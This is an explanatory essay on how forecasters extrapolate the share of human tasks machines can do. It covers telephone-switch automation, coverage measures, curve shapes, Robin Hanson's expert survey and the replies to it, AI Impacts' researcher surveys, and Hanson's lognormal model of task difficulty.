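# Extrapolating the share of human tasks that machines can do, and why forecasters reach different dates

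## What it means to extrapolate the share of tasks machines can do

Some forecasters estimate when machines will match people by extrapolating from the share of human tasks that machines can already do. They list these tasks, estimate what share of them machines could do at two or more dates, and extend the trend until the share reaches 100% or another chosen level. The target is usually human-level AI, meaning AI that does those tasks about as well as people do. The method is appealing partly because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence or a guess about which invention comes next.

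Extrapolating this share yields very different dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the method to researchers' estimates of progress and gets 32 to 372 years, depending on which researchers answered. Forecasters who use other methods on the latest evidence also disagree, though less widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces two forecasters who agree on a lot but give different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence (AI more competent than any human expert) in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Much of this kind of disagreement comes from choices forecasters make before they project anything, starting with what they count as a task that a machine "does".

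### Three meanings of coverage

Task coverage is the share of a stated list of human tasks that machines can do, or the share that they actually do. Some people instead use the term to mean the share that people have stopped doing. These three shares can differ widely, as the example of connecting telephone calls shows.

In early telephone exchanges, a human operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, mechanized this task. Almon Strowger invented the first mechanical switch in 1889, so machines could arguably connect calls from that year. But AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s found neither material savings nor better service, and the machinery matched operators on connection time and error rate only around 1917. The date when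 machines could do this task therefore differs by about 28 years, depending on whether they had to do it at all or as well as an operator.

Adoption came later still. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched to dial in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross give two main reasons for the delay. First, operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers, so replacing them with mechanical switches required changes to numbering, directories, handsets and accounts. Second, the machines paid off mostly in big cities, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers (45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs). Small rural exchanges never had this problem. According to an economic history from the Richmond Fed, managers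 also valued the operators' flexibility and disliked making customers dial for themselves.

Feigenbaum and Gross's figures show that the industry's telephone operators increased from roughly 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930. Machines took over about a third of AT&T's network in that decade, but the network was growing so fast that the number of operators still rose. *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that mechanical switching later eliminated most of these jobs, although the overall employment of later cohorts of young women did not drop because clerical and service jobs grew. A forecaster in 1930 could have correctly put coverage of this one task at 100%, 32% or zero, depending on whether they measured what machines could do, how widely machines were used, or how far the number of operators had fallen.

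Measurements of AI need the same care. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which collects thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, explicitly warns that its results concern capabilities, not adoption. "Can do" also needs a standard, as it did for the telephone switch. The rating instructions in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) separate the percentage of a worker's time that AI could save on a task from the percentage of the task that AI could complete end to end. A draft that needs only a brief check counts towards both, while one that a person must substantially revise counts only towards time saved.

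Low use can have causes other than low ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read it as proof of low ability in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where he called slow adoption an excuse for abilities that AI systems still lacked. The history of the telephone fits his view for the years before 1917 but fits it much less well for the next six decades, although better switches did help dial service reach smaller towns.

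The share of tasks machines can do also doesn't translate directly into lost jobs. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) point out that when a tool takes over one task, workers shift their time to the others, and demand for their labour can rise. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports that the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could largely attribute to automation.

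### The list and the clock

The share of tasks a machine can do depends on how the tasks are weighted. A hypothetical firm's work consists of ten tasks that take 40 paid hours a week. A machine can do six of the tasks, which together take 12 hours at $20 an hour. The other 28 hours cost $60 each. Coverage is then 60% by number of tasks, 30% by hours and 12.5% by wages. All three measures are reasonable. The number of tasks describes the range of the machine's abilities, hours describe how much labour it could free, and wages describe how much of the payroll it could affect. Forecasters go wrong when they combine a growth rate from one weighting with a starting level from another.

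The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, separates clean tasks, which have precise specifications and results that can often be checked automatically, from messy ones such as running a shop. AI systems are much better at clean tasks, and software engineering, which supplies many of the best-known measurements, is one of the cleanest kinds of paid work. Wiblin thinks AI systems are improving at messy work too, but says that no existing test can show whether the gap is closing. A forecaster who extrapolates from clean tasks to all tasks is assuming that the gap will close.

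The list of tasks itself changes over longer periods. Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) estimate in *New Frontiers* that most current US employment is in job tasks added since 1940. A correct forecast in 1940 of when machines would cover every task on that year's list would have missed most of the work people do now. Patel argues in his December 2025 essay that a worker's tasks also change from day to day, so no predefined set of skills can automate even a single job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

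The forecaster also has to choose what to measure progress against. Calendar years are the obvious choice, and they work as long as whatever drives progress keeps growing at its old pace. Suppose the driver is computing power, and each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points of coverage. While computing power grows tenfold every two years, coverage gains 5 points a year. If a tenfold increase starts taking five years, the gain drops to 2 points a year. With coverage at 50% and the slowdown about to begin, a forecaster who extrapolates over calendar years expects full coverage in 10 years, while one who extrapolates over computing power and foresees the slowdown expects it in 25.

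These numbers are made up, but the situation may not be far off. Wiblin notes that the AI industry is on track to be using a huge fraction of all the computer chips produced by 2030. After that, it can no longer grow by diverting chips from phones and games, as it partly can now.

Forecasters can also measure progress against research effort instead of calendar time. Research effort would accumulate faster if AI systems took over AI research, but how much faster is very unclear. According to Wiblin, if a company replaced its whole staff with AI, progress might only double in speed because experiments have to wait for computing power, or it might become ten or twenty times as fast.

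### The curve and the end point

Suppose, again with invented figures, that machines' coverage of some list of tasks rose from 0 to 50% in 50 years, an average of one percentage point a year. The simplest projection, linear extrapolation, assumes that coverage continues to grow at that rate and so reaches 100% in another 50 years. This assumes that the remaining half of the list will be as easy to automate as the half already covered.

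Alternatively, machines may take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. They took half of the list in the first 50 years, so they take half of the remainder in the next 50, which brings coverage to 75%. Another 50 years bring it to 87.5%, and it never reaches 100%. Coverage after *t* years is 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/50). The automation rate, the share of remaining tasks that machines take over in a year, is constant at about 1.4%, as if every remaining task had that chance of being automated each year.

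An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and then flattens near the top, can also pass through 50% in year 50. The version below is a logistic curve, which never reaches zero, so it starts at 1%.

| Year | Equal points a year | Constant share of what remains | S-shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 25 | 25% | 29% | 9% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75 | 75% | 65% | 91% |
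| 100 | 100% | 75% | 99% |

In year 25 the equal-points and constant-share curves are only four points apart. The choice of weights alone can move a coverage figure so much that a forecaster in year 50 would struggle to tell from the record which of the two curves the share had followed, even though they differ by 25 points in year 100. The S-shape is easier to recognise in hindsight, but to project it forward the forecaster has to know where the top is, and can infer little about that from the record until the curve has begun to bend.

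The share of tasks that machines can do may level off below 100%. In the economic model of *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), AI can do a task once its capability passes a threshold, which is higher for tasks where people have a greater advantage. Capability grows exponentially, but the share of tasks that AI can do approaches a ceiling at or below 100%, because some tasks require physical manipulation, social and emotional judgement or new creative ideas, and regulations reserve others for people. A separate S-shaped curve describes how many of the automatable tasks firms automate. If AI could do 60% of tasks and firms had automated a quarter of those, coverage would be 60% measured by what AI can do and 15% measured by what firms have automated.

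How much the choice of end point changes the forecast date depends on the curve. If machines gain the same number of percentage points each year, a forecaster who settles for 90% of tasks instead of all of them gets a date only 10 years earlier. If machines instead gain a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, then counting from year 50 they reach 90% after 116 years and 99% after 282 years, but never reach 100%. Forecasters who use the same record and rate can therefore reach very different dates if they require different shares of tasks.

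Published forecasts also give dates for different events. Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for superintelligence, while Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation. Patel compares their forecasts for a single event, that AI becomes more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, a real disagreement, though Patel reports that neither man thinks it is huge.

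### The receding finish line

All of this assumes that a forecaster can write down the list in advance. Steve Newman, a co-founder of the startup that became Google Docs, doubts this. In his 2023 Second Thoughts essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, he argues that people can see the full extent of some problems only after they have solved part of them.

Newman's main example is self-driving cars. Engineers cannot learn about windblown trash on the road until a car can keep to its lane, and the car must cope with trash before it can cover enough miles to meet fire crews and police cordons. Because each difficulty appears only after engineers have dealt with the one before it, even a careful planner could not have listed them all at the start. One driverless car, for example, entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Sixteen years after a promising 2007 competition, driverless cars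 had covered millions of miles, but Newman still judged them not ready for general use. He tells the history of cancer research the same way. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers learned that they were dealing with many diseases under one name.

A list of tasks can also mislead when a task is included as a sign of some wider ability. People once assumed that a machine would have to be able to think to play chess, since every chess player they knew of was a human with general intelligence. Programmers then built strong chess programs that lacked this wider ability and worked largely by searching through possible moves. Newman (2025) makes a related claim in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, that AI advances fastest where people find unnatural ways of doing things. On this view, critics who "move the goalposts" after each success are often correcting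 a list that was wrong.

Discovering new tasks increases the denominator in an extrapolation. If machines do 50 of 100 known tasks, but the work of getting there uncovers 50 more that they can't do, coverage is 33% rather than 50%. Newman concludes that time estimates that extrapolate from current capabilities are "always likely to be optimistic".

Extrapolating from current capabilities does not always overestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts and the general public had all expected less than happened. Todd's own extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026 were also too low. In 2023, Newman observed that language models had succeeded only at tasks a qualified person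 could finish in a few minutes in a single pass. That limit no longer holds. By July 2026, Wiblin reported that the best systems often complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Newman also distinguished tasks a new hire could do in the first five minutes from tasks that depend on context. This distinction seems to be holding up better, since it is close to the one Wiblin draws between clean and messy work.

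Todd and Newman can both be right, because Todd scored predictions about capabilities that people had already named, while Newman worries about tasks that nobody has named yet. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance and predicting when machines will be able to do all of them. But machines may do everything on that list by the predicted date and still fall short of human-level AI.

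## Hanson's survey of how far AI research has come, and the replies to it

The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated AI progress from researchers' estimates rather than from a list of tasks. From 2012 to 2017, he asked experienced researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the previous twenty years. Most said 10% or less, which leaves at least 180 years if progress continues at the same rate. That forecast now looks far too long for language tasks, though less clearly so for robots. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman argue that the method fails because researchers perceive most of the progress only near the end.

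### What Hanson asked

Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recounts that he presented a paper at a 2012 conference on probability in AI and began to think about how far the field had come. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video. He considered this good work on a very hard problem.

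Hanson guessed that in twenty years AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best, and that progress had not noticeably accelerated. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the question to experts he met at talks, workshops and private events, and about 15 people answered. He did not try to sample the field evenly, and some answers fit the question badly. For example, Timothy Meese, who said 5%, studies early vision in humans, so he may have been judging how well scientists understand human vision rather than how well machines can see.

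Hanson wanted the experts to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise have looked back and picked out the areas where AI had done well. This rule doesn't remove the problem Newman describes. A researcher who has spent twenty years finding out how hard it is for a robot to pick up a cup will think the goal is further away than it seemed at the start, and so will report that the field has covered a smaller fraction of the distance.

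It is also unclear what a percentage of this distance measures. If AI needs many separate insights of similar difficulty, a researcher can in principle count the ones already found and guess how many remain. Hanson leans towards this view. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described intelligence as having many tools, none of them fully general. His former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a few general principles to matter most. If Yudkowsky is right, a field could look stuck shortly before it succeeds, and the experts' percentages would mean very little.

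### From a fraction to a date

Suppose a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years. At a constant rate the whole distance takes *t*/*f* years, and *t* of those have already passed:

years remaining = *t*/*f* − *t*

For Hanson's question, *t* is 20, so an answer of 5% gives 400 − 20 = 380 years, and 10% gives 200 − 20 = 180 years. The table applies the formula to some of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

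| Expert and year of answer | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
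| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not recorded | Over 3,980 |

The formula is very sensitive when the fractions are small. Changing an expert's answer from 5% to 10% moves the forecast by 200 years, while changing it from 45% to 50% moves it by about four. The forecasts based on Cardie's and Kautz's answers, both about language, differ by a century. Some experts gave answers that can't be expressed as a percentage. Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years, which is a large practical change but perhaps a small part of the distance to human ability.

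A forecaster then has to combine the estimates for different subfields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and got a median of 372 years from 2020. (A 5% answer from 2012 implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020.) Hanson's own estimate in 2012 was vaguer: at least a century and maybe a great many. In his book *The Age of Em*, he gave two to four centuries for half of the subfields to reach human level. He said a broadly capable AI would probably take longer because it needs human-level ability in most of them, so the slowest subfields matter most by that standard. However, two of his experts said that AI had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) twenty years before he asked.

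Hanson's own evidence cast doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. Of the nine respondents who commented on the pace, three saw no change, two saw a slowdown and four saw acceleration. None of the experts from 2012 reported acceleration. The four who did responded in 2014 or later, and three of them placed it within the previous five years or less.

Acceleration greatly shortens the forecast. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in its first twenty years, and its pace then doubles in each following twenty-year period. It gains 10 points, then 20, then 40, reaching 75% after 80 years. The next period would add 80 points, so the last 25 take about six years. The field therefore finishes about 66 years after the expert's answer, instead of the 380 years it would need at a constant pace.

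### A second survey with shorter answers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a version of Hanson's question: how long they had worked in their area, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. From 107 answers, AI Impacts calculated a median of 36 years from 2020 to reach human-level ability, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Of the respondents, 67% said progress in their area was accelerating.

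Hanson suggested that the difference came from experience, because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts checked, the 69 respondents with less than ten years in their area had a median of 24 years, the 38 with at least ten years had a median of 86, and the eight with at least twenty had a median of 142. The last figure is unreliable because the group is so small, but the direction fits Hanson's suggestion. Experience still explains only part of the gap between 36 and 372 years.

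AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans' answers imply longer waits. One is that most progress is recent, so a newcomer's average covers only the fast years, while a veteran's also includes the slow years before them. The other is that newcomers overestimate the progress they have seen. The newcomers' rate is the better guide to the near future if the first explanation is right and fast progress continues, but the second explanation favours the veterans' rate. Young researchers may also report faster progress because they tend to join fast-moving fields, which in 2016 meant deep learning (the training of large neural networks).

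The experience gap may also be an artifact of the formula. Suppose that typical members of the three groups had worked in their areas for 5, 15 and 25 years. To produce medians of 24, 86 and 142 years, they would have had to answer about 15%, 14% and 15%. These tenures are invented but plausible, and they would produce the whole gap even if everybody gave nearly the same answer. Researchers may have had a vague sense that AI had come "some of the way" and chosen a percentage to express it, paying little attention to how many years the question covered. The formula would then give longer forecasts for researchers with longer careers.

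Another result suggests that respondents answered loosely. Those who named machine learning or deep learning as their area had a median of 32 years, and those who named a narrow subfield had a median of 44. Machine learning as a whole presumably reaches human level only once its subfields do, so it should take at least as long as they do.

Hanson defended the veterans in the AI Impacts interview. He argued that they have seen many problems and techniques, so they can list the simplifying assumptions behind an impressive demonstration such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players. People without this experience tend to think that a machine that can do one hard thing can do everything, as some researchers thought about chess in the 1960s. The veterans' experience is a good reason to trust them on what remains unsolved, but a weaker reason to trust them on how quickly a new technique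 will solve it, because most of that experience is with old techniques.

### What 372 more years of past growth would mean

Xu wrote up a different objection, based on interviews with Shulman. They assume for the sake of argument that Hanson's extrapolation is right, work out what it implies about computing power, and argue that the result is absurd.

The experts Hanson surveyed were describing two decades in which the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If "the same rate of progress" means progress under the same conditions, computing power must keep growing at that rate throughout the forecast period. Xu and Shulman calculate what 372 more years of such growth would lead to.

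Xu and Shulman calculate that if the world economy grows by 3.5% a year for 372 years and the largest training run (the computation that produces an AI model) keeps a constant share of it, spending on that run rises by a factor of about 10^5. The price of computing has historically fallen tenfold every 7.7 years, and 372 years contain about 48 such periods, so a dollar would buy 10^48 times as much computation. Together, these factors multiply the computation in the largest run by 10^53. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they use as their starting point, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a single training run in the 2390s would use about 10^76 FLOP.

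Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, helps show how large this is. All the sunlight that has reached the Earth since it formed would supply enough energy for somewhat less than 10^55 erasures at room temperature. The forecast therefore requires at least 10^21 times more computation than an ideal machine that erases information as it works could have done with that energy.

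Xu and Shulman know that computing power will never grow this much, but they argue that AI is very unlikely to need so much, because evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation than 10^76 FLOP and without any engineers. If AI needs far less, and computing power keeps growing for a while, the last 95% of the distance can't take nineteen times as long as the first 5%.

The argument weakens quickly as the forecast gets shorter. For the 142 years implied by the eight veterans, the same assumptions give about 10^43 FLOP. Xu and Shulman call this more arguable but still extremely high, since it is around the level they associate with evolution. For 36 years the result is only about 10^28 FLOP, which is not absurd. Xu and Shulman object to the short forecasts for another reason. In the years before the 2016 survey, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about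 tenfold a year, much faster than prices fell, because companies kept increasing their spending. Spending can't keep growing that fast for thirty years, so a forecast that extrapolates progress from those years assumes growth in computation that won't continue.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

The obvious reply is that AI progress has always been limited by researchers' ideas, not by computing power. Even someone with unlimited computers might not know how to build a human-level AI. If so, another 372 years of research at the old pace would not require anything physically impossible. The thousandfold growth in computing power would have accompanied past progress without driving it.

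Anyone can make this reply, but it fits poorly with Hanson's other writing. He has suggested that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but can't explore most of them until hardware improves. On this view, even progress that seems to come from clever ideas results from cheaper computers. He has also argued that exponential growth in hardware should produce roughly linear growth in automation, and he built this idea into a model where task difficulty follows a lognormal distribution.

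Exponentially better computers could produce only steady progress in AI. In many search problems, each additional element doubles the number of combinations to check, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. An early defender of Hanson's estimate argued that AI problems are typically of this kind, so steady progress is to be expected. But people solve practical versions of these problems with brains of fixed size, presumably by using shortcuts that avoid checking every combination. A machine that finds similar shortcuts doesn't need twice the computing power for each added element.

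In another passage, Hanson measures the remaining progress in doublings of the world economy rather than in years. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. He imagines brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, arriving after ten of them. If the emulations' economy doubled every month, the other ten would take ten months. Xu and Shulman take this as a sign that he does think AI needs enormous growth in inputs.

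They are probably right about that, though the amount depends heavily on which input he means. Twenty doublings would make the economy about a million times larger, which is strange but far short of 10^53. The two figures differ so much because computing power grew about a thousandfold while the economy only roughly doubled. Hanson's forecast survives the reductio if the relevant input is the size of the economy, but not if it is hardware, as his explanation of algorithms implies. Xu sent Hanson a draft of the argument and got no response.

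### Why most of the progress may seem to come late

The reductio leaves open what the experts' answers meant, since they knew their fields and presumably weren't making the answers up. Xu and Shulman suggest that the experts were reporting something real, but on a scale that can't be extrapolated in a straight line.

They illustrate this with compound interest, where a linear forecast depends on the scale used to measure progress. Somebody invests $1 at 10% a year and wants $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. Measured in dollars, the investor is a tenth of the way there at $1 billion, after 217 years. Only 24 years remain, but extrapolating linearly from that point gives a total of 2,174 years. Measured in factors of ten, the investor is a tenth of the way there at $10, after 24 years, and extrapolating linearly gives the right total.

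If the experts' sense of distance resembles the dollar scale, their low percentages are compatible with a fairly early arrival. Xu and Shulman use chimpanzees to examine whether people judge ability this way. A human's brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's. When chimpanzees appeared, more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans had passed, and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had occurred. Yet if a laboratory built an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities, researchers would probably rate it at much less than 90% of the way to human level.

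If an observer of evolution had rated the chimpanzee at 20%, Hanson's formula would have predicted that humans would take four times as long to appear as evolution had already taken. They actually took about 1% of the time already elapsed, so the forecast would have been too long by a factor of roughly 400.

The example makes it plausible that ratings of ability rise late, but AI need not repeat the pattern. Much of the gap between chimpanzees and modern people comes from culture, which humans accumulated over thousands of generations. Hanson told AI Impacts that, according to the research on human uniqueness, language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain. This partly supports Xu and Shulman, because modest improvements had huge effects. But language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of that culture. They may have gained its benefits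 early, which would leave less to gain from it later.

Evolution's record on Earth could also make intelligence look easier to produce than it is, because of a selection effect. Only an intelligent species can look back on how it evolved, and evolution may have failed to produce one on countless other planets. Xu and Shulman don't think this hides much extra difficulty, partly because separate branches of the animal kingdom evolved similar abilities independently.

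Even if all of this is correct, it only undermines the forecast of 372 years. If the scale rises late, a field that an expert rates at 5% could be ten years from the end or a hundred, and a forecaster can't tell which from the 5% alone.

### What became of the subfields

The first answers are now more than a decade old, so some of them can be compared with events. Cardie's 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, which would put language at 33% in 2026. Kautz's rate would put it at 15%. Both figures are hard to defend. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander reviewed a list of milestones soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and judged that AI could already transcribe accented speech as well as people, answer factual questions better than experts, and write a high school history essay. Another critic of Hanson remarked at around the same time that it was becoming hard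 to name a language-processing task at which models still fell short of people. That was over three years ago, and Todd found that AI experts also underestimated the progress of the last 18 months.

At Mitchell's rate, research on analogical reasoning would be less than 9% of the way to human ability by 2026. Her best-known work uses letter-string puzzles, such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" In an informal trial around 2023, an OpenAI model solved nine out of ten such puzzles. Ten puzzles are very few, and letter strings are a small part of what people do with analogies. Mitchell had also written a program for such puzzles before the twenty years her estimate covers. But she built that program specifically for them, whereas the OpenAI model was a general language model, and it is hard to see how a field only 8% of the way to human ability could produce a general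 model that did this well.

For robotic grasping, however, Dollar's answer implies that the field had covered less than 2% of the distance by 2026. That is probably too pessimistic, since robots have clearly improved, though they are still behind people at handling ordinary objects. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were too optimistic about laundry. They thought there was an even chance that AI would fold it as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but it couldn't when Alexander checked. Patel reports that in late November 2026 Erdil expected robots to do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed within the next year.

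Hanson's respondents were partly right about how subfields compared. Cardie gave language the highest figure of any subfield still short of human level, and Dollar gave grasping one of the lowest. The relative progress of the two since then has roughly matched those figures. With so few answers, this may be luck, but experts could plausibly tell which problems were seeing progress while having very little idea how many years the rest would take.

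The subfields also advanced together, whereas the extrapolation assumes they advance separately. ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones on Alexander's list, including answering open-ended questions and writing essays. A technique that works across many subfields makes all their past rates of progress obsolete at once, and researchers who each report only on their own subfield cannot account for it.

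There is now some direct evidence on whether the pace is constant. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. A single doubling of the pace would only shorten Hanson's forecast from 380 years to 190. For the forecast to fall to decades, the pace would have to keep rising or the experts' percentages would have to be wrong.

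### What Hanson has said since

Hanson knew in 2019 that AI researchers usually gave much shorter forecasts than his, but he had reasons to keep his at a century or more. He told AI Impacts that people who say "40 or 50 years" give much longer times when asked when people will lose their jobs, although the job losses should come at about the same time if machines do everything more cheaply. He thinks the answers differ because people considering distant, abstract matters rely on simple theories, trust them too much and neglect messy details. By asking experts how far their field had actually progressed over twenty years, he tried to bring them back to what they had seen.

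He also argued that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive by surprise. If it could arrive at random, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance in any one year would be 1 in 200, which he agreed is high enough to worry about. But he thought innovation consists mostly of many small steps, with an occasional bigger one. His best evidence is citations of research papers, since the few most-cited papers collect only a small share of all citations. A field that moves in small steps and is only halfway to its goal has almost no chance of reaching it within five years. He counted AlphaGo as a bigger step, though no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

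In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150. This is the most recent of his printed forecasts found for this report. It is undated, but he made it when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He called his uncertainty wide, but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't come in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also thought brain emulations a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

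By then he was citing payments instead of the experts' fractions. The world economy spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he would start to worry about AI displacing people once that share was high. He also recalled that in 1983 dramatic demonstrations persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school to work on it. He was wrong, and he has seen similar demonstrations in every decade since.

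Measuring progress by payments for AI avoids having to guess what "5% of the way" means. But payments lag behind capability, because firms pay for AI only after it works well enough to sell and they have reorganised around it. AT&T took decades to reorganise around the mechanical switch. AI's share of payments could also grow exponentially and look negligible until shortly before it dominates.

### When researchers give a date directly

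AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly for dates, in four rounds so far. It asks about two events, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour. It defines the first as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which researchers thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

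| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 round was the one that also asked about fractional progress. From the direct answers in that round, AI Impacts calculates a median of 40 years, or 2056, the same year that the fractions imply. (The 2061 in the table comes from other summaries of the same survey.) This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because answers to the question about occupations gave a date in the next century.

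The gap between the columns is the inconsistency Hanson complained about. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet in every round the date for occupations is at least 56 years later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers into a single estimate and finds that people report the earlier dates far more widely than the later ones. Someone who hears only the 2042 date misses the researchers' much later answer about occupations.

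The record on smaller questions is also mixed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Alexander found that, of those he could grade, six came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, which is an excellent result. When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the new respondents did badly, with nine milestones coming earlier than they expected and none later. They predicted 2027 for a poker victory that had already happened in 2019, and they expected AI to need four to ten years for five things that ChatGPT did about three months after the survey closed.

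Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, whatever the current year is. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved by six years if the researchers had only been repeating the same number, and not at all if they had been predicting fixed dates. The same habit could have led researchers with very different careers to give a steady 15%. Hanson was right to distrust the direct answers, but his own question is prone to the same kind of guessing.

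Researchers did change their forecasts once language models became widely known. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median date for machines being able to do every task was about 13 years earlier than the one respondents had given a year before. In the next round, the date moved another five years earlier. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and the end of 2024, although only eight years had passed.

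The sample may bias these dates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field. But the latest round probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before AI Impacts published their forecasts.

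## How the spread of task difficulty sets the pace of automation

The long forecasts from Hanson's survey depend on AI progressing at a steady pace. His blog post *Lognormal Jobs* explains how automation could be steady even though computers improve exponentially. Hanson argues that jobs may differ enormously in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. If the hardest jobs need billions of times as much as the easiest, a computer ten times as powerful can take over only a few more. He therefore disagrees with the many people he met who believed that exponential technology must have an exponential effect on society, and that the first visible effects would warn of enormous ones to come.

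### A threshold for every job

Hanson imagines that each kind of job has a threshold, the amount of computing power at which a machine can first do it. He supposes that these thresholds are lognormally distributed, so their logarithms form a bell curve. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, most jobs lie around the middle and fewer lie towards either end. Computing power that grows exponentially moves along this scale at a constant speed, and machines can do every job whose threshold it has passed.

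Hanson describes this in words and a diagram. As a formula, it is:

coverage = Φ((log₁₀ *C* − *m*)/*s*)

*C* is the available computing power, *m* is the average of the log thresholds, and *s* is their spread (the standard deviation, in orders of magnitude). Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Coverage is 50% when log₁₀ *C* equals *m*, 16% when log₁₀ *C* equals *m* − *s*, and 84% when log₁₀ *C* equals *m* + *s*.

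Hanson supports the lognormal shape only by remarking that many things follow it. His evidence for a steady pace is his impression that computers have displaced people at a roughly steady rate over the long run. He also expects bursts and lulls where jobs clump on the scale.

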